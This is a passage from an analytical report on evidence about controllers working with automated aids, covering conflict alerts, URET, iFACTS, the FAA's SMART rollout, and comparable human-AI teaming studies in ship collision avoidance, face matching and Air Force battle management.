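This result is encouraging about controllers but is weaker evidence about the alert. Five facilities is a small sample for detecting a relationship, and they may have differed in traffic and training as well as in false alerts. If controllers usually find a conflict by watching the traffic, their response to the conflict is weak evidence of how much they trust the alert. A cry-wolf effect would show up mainly when a controller had missed the conflict and needed the warning.

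False-alert rates elsewhere have been higher, though the studies did not all define a bad alert the same way:

| Study | Alerts | Share judged false or a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | En-route, five American facilities | 47% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | En-route, United States | 62% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Around airports, United States | 44% |
| Cranfield study | Upper airspace, West Africa | 99.4% |

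*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) based its estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. Such nuisance alerts can be technically correct but come when the controller has no use for them. The West African figure is from *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), in which experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. A controller would have seen a true alert about twice a year at most, so the reassuring American result may not apply there.

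At Überlingen the controller did need the alert, but maintenance work had disabled the visual version, and he had received no notice of this from the system or his colleagues. The BFU concluded that the visual alert would have drawn his attention in time to prevent the loss of separation. At the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, a controller received an alert about two minutes before the collision, but he couldn't reach Zurich because the phone lines were down. Zurich's audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

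## What tools in daily use have shown

Controllers use other aids besides conflict alert every day. Studying these tools in service has an advantage over simulation because the traffic is real and the controllers know their sectors. But researchers usually have to compare a centre before and after it adopted a tool, and much else changes in the meantime.

Four tools have reached daily use and come with published figures:

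| Tool | What it computes | How far ahead | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), United States | Pairs of aircraft that may lose separation | Up to 20 minutes | Data and radar controllers |
| Traffic Management Advisor, United States | Landing order and a scheduled time for each arrival | Less than an hour | Traffic managers set the schedule and en-route controllers meet it |
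| iFACTS, Britain | Flight paths, and how close aircraft will pass | Up to 18 minutes | En-route controllers |
| SMART, United States | Where demand will exceed capacity | Hours or more | Planners and local managers |

### Shorter routes with URET

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed URET and tried it at the Indianapolis and Memphis centres in the late 1990s. The FAA began installing the production version in December 2001, starting at Kansas City. Besides warning of conflicts, URET let controllers test a shortcut before offering it to a pilot, so the FAA measured its benefit mainly by the distance that route changes saved. Around 2001, the FAA estimated that URET was saving about $1.5 million a month at Indianapolis and Memphis.

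Controllers gave shortcuts long before they had URET, so only the increase in distance saved can count as a benefit of the tool. Even that increase can overstate the benefit. Suppose an airliner's planned route runs 100 miles to a waypoint, turns 30 degrees and continues for another 100 miles. A direct route from the start is 193.2 miles, which saves 6.8 miles. If the controller had offered the shortcut 50 miles later, about six minutes at cruising speed, the flight would still have saved 4.5 miles. A tool that prompts the earlier clearance therefore saves only 2.3 more miles, but all 6.8 are included when the benefit is measured by the total distance saved by route changes.

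The Indianapolis centre also used URET to review standing height restrictions, which kept some flights low to separate them from other streams of traffic. Lifting a restriction saves fuel, and a probe like URET may make managers more willing to lift it. But nobody knows how many restrictions they would have lifted without one.

### Less delay with arrival scheduling

NASA's Traffic Management Advisor predicts when each aircraft will reach an airport and works out a landing schedule that leaves enough space between arrivals. It shows controllers how long each aircraft must be delayed, and they decide whether to slow it down or lengthen its path. Delaying an aircraft at high altitude burns less fuel than having it circle near the airport.

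NASA and the FAA tested the Traffic Management Advisor at the Fort Worth centre during about 40 rush periods in one month of 1996. *Design and Operational Evaluation of the Traffic Management Advisor* (Swenson and colleagues, 1997) compared these with similar periods without the tool and found one to two minutes less delay per aircraft. En-route controllers also felt their workload was lower. This is better evidence than most before-and-after figures, because both sets of periods came from the same centre and much the same operation. The FAA later reported about 3% to 5% more arrivals at peak times where it had installed the tool.

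Still, a small drop in traffic can reduce delay by that much. Suppose a runway can handle 40 landings an hour, and 44 aircraft arrive at a steady rate over one hour. The queue grows to four aircraft, the last one waits six minutes, and the average delay is three minutes. If only 42 aircraft arrive, the average delay falls to 1.5 minutes. If 44 arrive but a scheduling tool raises the runway's capacity to 42, the average delay falls to 1.4 minutes. A drop in traffic of less than 5% therefore has almost the same effect as a useful tool, and the two are hard to tell apart unless researchers match the rush periods closely.

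A second NASA tool, the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, advised approach controllers on which runway to use and in what order aircraft should land. Controllers did the spacing themselves. NASA's researchers reported that landings at busy times rose by about a tenth in trials at Dallas/Fort Worth in 1996. The FAA installed the tool at several other facilities but later abandoned it, partly because it was hard to adapt to each airport's procedures. The Dallas result may well have been real, but it came from an airport whose controllers had helped develop the tool.

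### More capacity with iFACTS

NATS introduced iFACTS (Interim Future Area Control Tools Support) at its Swanwick centre in 2011. The software predicts each aircraft's path, shows how close pairs will pass and lets the controller try out a clearance. It also warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance. It is conventional rule-based software and does not propose manoeuvres.

NATS credits iFACTS with raising the capacity of its sectors by around 15% on average. Managers set a sector's capacity, which limits how many flights may enter in an hour, so the figure partly reflects their confidence in the new system. It would measure performance only if controllers handled the extra flights at least as safely as before. If conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, 15% more flights bring 32% more conflicts, so even an unchanged number of losses of separation would be an improvement.

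Controllers at Swanwick also gave up their paper flight strips when iFACTS was introduced, and had to learn a new way of working. British traffic in 2011 was still below its peak before the 2008 recession, which would have kept delays down whatever tools controllers used. The 15% figure covers the new tools and the new way of working together, and it comes from the organisation that chose them.

### What else changed

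URET's national rollout is an even clearer case. It began three months after the attacks of September 2001, when American air traffic had fallen sharply. In January 2005, while the rollout was still under way, the FAA cut the vertical separation minimum between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000, which added six cruising levels. If a controller could then offer more direct routes and better altitudes, the reason could have been URET, the lighter traffic, or the extra levels.

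Comparing a centre that has the tool with one that doesn't removes changes that affect both. In this invented example, the figures are average minutes of delay per flight:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre that adopted the tool | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Centre that did not | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The simple comparison attributes a three-minute drop in delays to the tool, but delays would probably have fallen by two minutes without it. The remaining minute is a fair estimate of the tool's effect only if delays at the two centres would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Neighbouring centres also exchange traffic, so a tool that helps one may increase or reduce delays at the other.

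Even the remaining minute can't be credited to the software alone, because controllers who get a new tool also get training, attention from managers and often new procedures. This may not matter much to an aviation authority deciding whether to buy the whole package. But it matters a great deal for working out whether the software or the new procedures produced the benefit, and whether another centre could get the same benefit from the procedures alone.

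Changes in safety are even harder to measure, because losses of separation are rare. Suppose a centre averages 20 a year and a tool prevents a fifth of them. The average falls to 16, but a centre with no tool and an unchanged average of 20 would record 16 or fewer in about 22% of years. Combining data from many centres reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for changes in how they count. In the United States, recorded controller errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, so a tool introduced in 2010 could have seemed to increase errors even if it prevented some. The FAA attributed the rise largely to a new reporting scheme that did not punish controllers for admitting mistakes. The Transportation Department's inspector general doubted that better reporting explained all of it.

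None of the figures for these tools can show that controllers and software together beat both controllers alone and software alone, since no authority has let the software run the same traffic by itself. For URET and iFACTS, that would mean adding a program to choose and send clearances, which would make them different systems. The controllers in the baseline also had automated help; those in America, for example, already had conflict alert when URET arrived. At best, the figures show that controllers did better with more help than with less.

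### SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the 22 June announcement of the SMART contract, presents the tool as part of a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. That system estimates current and future traffic flows from flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions, and compares them with capacity. SMART uses those data to coordinate schedules and routes, mainly before takeoff. The FAA awarded the software company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract for both. Ryan puts the contract's value at $875 million.

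The FAA expects the two systems to identify delays and spare airspace "days, weeks, and even months in advance". Its one-page summary of SMART also describes forecasts and recommendations that the software updates throughout the day. These are very different from forecasts made months ahead, when the software can use airline schedules and typical weather but cannot predict where a thunderstorm will be. The early results the FAA has published concern individual flights on new routes, so they provide little evidence about the longer forecasts.

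At first, the FAA planned to limit SMART to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser on certification, called this a "bounded introduction", according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026).

Accounts differ on who may refuse SMART's recommendations. Ryan says local managers decide whether to carry them out. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report, says local controllers decide. The difference matters if a manager accepts a new route that the controller handling the flight thinks is unwise. Either way, the FAA rules out using SMART to take control of an aircraft.

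### What testing came first

Little public information is available about testing of SMART, and neither the June announcement nor the one-page summary reports an evaluation. In the announcement, the head of Air Space Intelligence calls the technology "commercially proven" and says major airlines already use it. Experience at airlines is relevant, but an airline plans its own flights, while the FAA has to balance the demands of all airlines.

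The schedule was also short. On 16 June, according to the Centre for Aviation, the FAA had not yet named a supplier and still had to define important functions. It announced the contract six days later and began using SMART 13 weeks after that. The agency may have tested the software thoroughly in that time, or before it signed the contract, but it has not published any test results.

The lawmakers who called for a pause in October asked in their letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage. They also asked whether the government had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal policy applies that label to AI used in traffic control systems and requires testing before deployment,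 an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for operators.

Several sources had told the signatories that front-line safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. The signatories worried that overworked staff would rely too heavily on the software's recommendations. Washington was a sensitive place to start because a collision there between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025.

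Not everyone affected opposed the idea. In April, Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, welcomed help with managing the system before the day begins, but insisted that "humans will separate airplanes" (AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). The head of the airlines' trade association praised SMART in the FAA's June announcement. But by September, airline officials were saying it was not ready to transform flight operations immediately, according to a Politico report that the lawmakers cite.

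### The replies so far

A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and said that AI would give controllers information rather than make decisions (Ryan, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*, 2026). On launch day, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for SMART to be suspended. By 2 October, a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). He still had others, since *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) lists him among the signers of the October letter.

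The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation of SMART around Washington would come before any national rollout. Counted from the launch, those 90 days would have ended on 20 December. The FAA extended SMART to Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and then to all 22 centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats, some of whom had requested an audit in October, wrote again. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that they had still seen no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated SMART properly. They asked what data the FAA had used, what would happen in an outage, and whether managers had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, and they wanted a reply by 30 November.

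Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a cause or contributor because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt that explanation. This is another case where a before-and-after comparison could easily link a new tool to an unrelated event.

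### Results to date

The FAA counted 180 rerouted flights in the first 50 days, or fewer than four a day. At the reported average saving of 10 minutes each, they saved 30 hours of flying in total. The average covers only flights that SMART "helped reroute", so it would leave out any flights that waited longer to make room for them. Like the URET figures, it also compares each flight with a route the aircraft never flew. According to Slashdot, the one example the FAA gave the *Dallas Morning News* was an unidentified cargo flight with a shorter route into Dallas/Fort Worth.

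The FAA could have learned more from SMART's gradual start by comparing centres that had the tool with those that didn't, especially if it had chosen at random which centres got it first. The November expansion ended that opportunity. The agency could still hide SMART's recommendations from planners on randomly chosen days and compare delays across the whole network on days with and without them. This would separate the tool's effect from changes in staffing and weather, which would affect both kinds of day alike.

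On days when the recommendations are hidden, analysts could also estimate in a simulation what would have happened if managers had carried out every one of them. That would provide a rough score for automation alone, which none of the older tools has. In their letter, the lawmakers ask whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the specialists in Washington improve SMART's advice by filtering it.

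### Planning hours ahead and separating minutes ahead

Good results from SMART would still not show that AI can help keep aircraft apart. A flight that takes off 10 minutes late and flies at 480 knots will be 80 miles behind its planned position. A planner counting how many aircraft will enter a sector between noon and one o'clock can usually ignore this, because most flights will still enter within the same hour. For controllers, 80 miles is 16 times the separation minimum, so a forecast made before take-off can't help them decide which of two aircraft should turn.

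Managers also have more time than controllers to correct mistakes. If SMART sends too many flights towards a sector, managers can delay some of them on the ground, and the controllers can refuse more traffic. A wrong clearance may leave only a minute or two to correct it. A planning tool can therefore save a lot of time on average while making errors that would be unacceptable in a tool that separates aircraft.

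Planning affects safety indirectly. A bad forecast can leave a controller with too many aircraft, and overloaded controllers are worse at noticing when other software fails. Researchers would have to look for this effect in the sectors that receive the traffic, because they could not detect it from the time and fuel saved.

Evidence about separation tools is an equally uncertain guide to planning tools. The lawmakers cite decades of research on overreliance on automated recommendations, but much of the air traffic control evidence comes from tasks that give people seconds or minutes to decide. SMART's specialists may have longer to check a recommendation and can consult colleagues. They may also check less carefully because they know someone else will review their advice. Smith and colleagues' *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025),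 written for the FAA, covers both air traffic control and traffic flow management, but each still needs its own tests. No operational results exist yet for AI that separates aircraft, since even ARGOS remains a prototype.

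## Evidence from similar work

No AI yet keeps aircraft apart in live traffic, so some of the evidence on how controllers would work with one has to come from other jobs. The most useful comparisons are jobs where, as in air traffic control, a person watches for a rare danger, has little time, and gets advice that is sometimes wrong. Avoiding collisions at sea is the closest match. Checking faces against passports is less similar, but researchers regularly score people, software and the two together on the same test.

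### Avoiding a collision at sea

When two ships' paths cross, one keeps its course and speed and the other passes behind it, usually by turning right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg gave students an advice program called Caskade that sometimes recommended turning left in front of the other ship instead.

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each handled 40 encounters. Caskade gave its advice after 16 seconds, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The advice was right in 28 (87.5%) of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. Students knew that Caskade made mistakes, but not how often. They followed correct advice 82% of the time when it was to turn right and 61% when it was to turn left.

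The students followed 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the wrong advice. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice then turned the right way, the students would have chosen the best direction only about 67% of the time, about 20 percentage points below Caskade. Every student had the aid, so there is no score for people working alone. Pharmer and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment Caskade was only slightly better than unaided people, so it may not have helped these students.

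In that earlier experiment, Caskade did not account for the rule about passing behind. Once it did and students knew this, they more often followed correct advice to turn left (61%, up from 48%) and less often followed wrong advice (68%, down from 85%). An informative explanation should have this effect, but the program and the students also differed between the experiments, so the explanation may not be the cause of all of the improvement.

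The second experiment, with 56 students, concentrated Caskade's errors in the hard encounters, where a left and a right turn would leave similar distances between the ships. Half of the students also saw how confident the program was:

| Encounter | Advice correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 58% | 65–69% | 64% |

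Students relied on the aid less when the problem was harder, though the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. Students who saw the confidence figures followed the advice about as often as those who didn't (75% and 72%), and their manoeuvres were no safer.

The confidence figures on the screen may have been part of the problem. Caskade's accuracy varied by 42 percentage points between easy and hard encounters, while its displayed confidence varied by 15 at most. A student who believed the display would have thought that advice on easy encounters was wrong at least a fifth of the time, although it was never wrong. The experiment shows that this display didn't help, but a better calibrated one might.

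By the same calculation as before, the students chose the best direction at most 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Caskade. The best direction was judged on safety, efficiency and the rules of the road, so a wrong turn was not always dangerous. When the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it.

### Finding the hostile ship on a radar screen

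*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested an aid that directs attention, much as a conflict probe does. The 126 participants saw their own ship and six others on a simplified naval radar display. One of the six was either hunting or shadowing the participant's ship. To find out which, participants moved their ship and watched how the others responded. After the fifth move, the aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile.

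People alone were right about 50% of the time, the aid alone 87%, and the two together 75%. The team did better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. The comparison is slightly unfair to the team, because people had to name both the ship and its behaviour, while the aid only had to pick out a ship. Participants who chose the right ship also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so the team probably found the right ship in about 81% of cases, still below the aid's 87%.

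The aid's accuracy also depended on when its human partner stopped. In simulations it rose with every move, approaching 94% after about 24, but participants with the aid stopped after an average of 16 moves, compared with 20 without it. Controllers using a conflict probe face the same trade-off between acting early and waiting for a more accurate prediction.

Half of the participants also saw an explanation for the highlighting, for example that a ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid more but were no more accurate, and they agreed with its mistakes about as often as the others did. They seem to have read the explanation, since they paused when it first appeared. It may have told them little they couldn't see for themselves once the highlighting had shown them where to look.

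At the end, participants did two more cases without the aid and scored lower than they had at the start. Two cases per person is a small test, but there was no sign that anyone had learned to do the task better from 16 cases with the aid. Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six moving ships left people with no attention to spare for learning.

### Matching faces

Border officers and bank staff often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Most people find this difficult with strangers. Face recognition software calculates a similarity score for the two faces and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

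In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with an algorithm's answers shown. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) let 129 people look at each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. Both experiments used a real neural network's answers but added errors on the pairs closest to its threshold.

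In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm that judged all 160 face pairs correctly. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

| Experiment | People alone | Algorithm alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues | 82% | 95% | 91% |
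| Hua and colleagues | 65% | 92% | 79% |
| Mueller and colleagues | 64% (pilot test) | 100% | Better than alone, but nobody reached 100% |

Participants could have matched the algorithm by copying its answers. In the first two experiments they knew exactly how accurate it was, yet 127 of Carragher's 160 participants predicted that they would score below its 95%. The 130 who said they trusted the algorithm typically improved by 10 points, compared with about 6 for the rest, but neither group matched its accuracy.

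Participants in Hua's experiment lost points because they were only slightly more willing to accept the algorithm's good corrections than its bad ones. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that participants who had been wrong switched to the algorithm's correct answer only about half the time. Those who had been right switched to its wrong answer between 31% and 45% of the time, depending on how long they had seen the faces. This may be partly because the photographs had disappeared by then, so participants couldn't check them again. Controllers, however, can look at the traffic again after an alert.

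Face-matching research also shows that people miss a larger share of mismatches, the dangerous cases, when they are rare. In earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly half when only 10% were. Mueller's experiment also used 10%. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" from the algorithm became more inclined to answer "match", which lets an impostor through when the faces differ. Those who saw the similarity score were no better at telling faces apart, but they were less biased towards "match" and changed their confidence less when the score was near the threshold.

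Unlike Caskade's confidence figures, these scores came from the algorithm's real calculations. A conflict probe could similarly show the predicted miss distance and its margin of error along with the red alert.

### Emergency response

People can also work with AI as a teammate instead of taking advice from it. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* describes an experiment with NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teams respond to emergencies in a city. The researchers compared three-member teams of all humans, two humans and one AI, one human and two AIs, and all AIs. All-human teams scored lowest, mixed teams higher and all-AI teams highest.

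The mixed teams did better than all-human teams but not better than AI alone. Each AI took a person's place, so the mixed teams may have done better because the AI was better at the job, not because people and AI worked well together. People in mixed teams rated their shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, even though the mixed teams performed better, so these ratings were a poor guide to performance.

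AI teammates don't always improve a team's performance. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a drone-operation study in which all-human teams were more efficient because they coordinated better. Coordination also matters when a controller and software share a sector, as the late Amsterdam arrivals in de Rooij's experiment showed.

### Battle management in the US Air Force

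Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons in combat, so like air traffic controllers, they follow many moving objects under time pressure. In 2025, the US Air Force held three two-week trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams built AI tools for battle managers.

The first trial, in April, came closest to a test of teams. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the teams decided seven times faster and that the software made about as many errors as people did. It gives no error rate for the teams. Everyone used the software second, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

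In a July experiment, people and software chose weapons for targets. A general told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in eight seconds, but some of the software's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as on par with people in accuracy. It also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid.

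At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. Someone who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need almost 17 hours to get through an hour's output. When a person has to approve every plan, the software's speed is useful only if the software also narrows the plans down to a few good ones.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the September trial, people without AI took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were valid, while the best tool took under a minute and 97% of its plans were valid. One participant called some of the AI's output "80% solutions" and a good starting point, but the Air Force has not said how good the plans were after people had worked on them.

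The comparison also favours the software. It sets the best of several tools against people in general, and the trial's director acknowledged that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training (Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026)). Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people under pressure forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of them so its software could use them.

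The Air Force measured its own trials. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators in the July trial and was a partner in the other two. The published results come from officials and public affairs staff, and the underlying data do not seem to be public. In a further trial in July 2026, the laboratory's software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) also reports faster decisions in another experiment.

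### Cases in which the team beat both members

Face matching offers examples of complementarity, but mostly when a formula combines the answers of people and algorithms. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and algorithms judged the same faces independently, and combining their judgements statistically gave more accurate results than either achieved alone. People can contribute because algorithms sometimes make mistakes that are obvious to a human, such as matching two people who appear to be of different sexes.

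A few of Carragher's participants scored 100% with the algorithm's help, better than the algorithm's own 95%. To do this, they had to catch both of its errors and accept all 38 of its correct answers. Some of them may be unusually good at this, but 40 pairs are too few to tell. Three other participants scored 100% on their first 40 pairs without help, then each made one to three mistakes with the algorithm.

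The best-measured case close to air traffic control is the crossing-aircraft experiment by Strickland and colleagues, in which people working with automated advice narrowly beat both people alone and the automation alone. The participants had no special knowledge, but the experiment included no borderline pairs of aircraft, so they could often see from the aircraft's paths that the advice was wrong. A real conflict probe is more likely to be wrong about pairs that a controller would also find difficult.

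### Four features compared

The cases differ in how good each member was, whether they made the same mistakes, how much time people had, and whether either one knew something the other didn't:

| Task | Relative skill | Overlap of errors | Time to decide | Information only one member had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding ships | Aid probably slightly better | Aid failed more in hard encounters (second experiment) | 8 seconds | None apparent |
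| Naval radar | Aid much better | Not reported | Up to 35 moves | None apparent |
| Matching faces | Algorithm much better | Partial | 2 to 10 seconds to look in one experiment | None |
| NeoCITIES | AI better | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Air Force, September | Best tool much better | Not reported | One hour | Same briefing for both |
| Crossing aircraft | About equal | Little, by design | 8 seconds | None |

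Relative skill fits the results best. Where the machine was much better than the person and scores exist for the person, the machine and the team, the team scored between the other two. It closed about 70% of the gap between person and machine in the radar experiment and in Carragher's, and 50% in Hua's. By the formula for combining judgements, even an ideal team with independent errors would have scored about 93% in Hua's experiment, less than a percentage point above the algorithm. Nearly all of the shortfall came from people rejecting good advice.

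Teams were not guaranteed to outperform both people and the algorithm alone, even when the two made different errors. People's ratings of how similar two matching faces looked correlated at about 0.5 with the algorithm's scores, so each side had some information that the other lacked. But Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the algorithm made its errors either on pairs that people found easy or on pairs they found hard. The team did equally well in both cases, so people apparently failed to use their advantage even on the easy pairs.

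Having less time to look only slightly reduced participants' final accuracy in Hua's experiment, from 80% with ten seconds to 78% with two. When they had only two seconds, they relied on the algorithm more and gained more from it, which made up for most of what they had missed. That reliance is useful when the algorithm is right 92% of the time, but it would be dangerous with a poor one.

None of these experiments clearly gave the person relevant information that the machine lacked, so they don't test the best argument for a human controller. A controller may hear from a pilot that an aircraft can't climb, or know that a colleague in the next sector is about to turn another aircraft. The closest example in these trials is the plan with the wrong sensor for the weather. An experienced officer might have spotted that error, but the Air Force hasn't reported how many such errors people caught.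 Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving some facts only to the controller, then scoring the controller, the software and the team on the same traffic.
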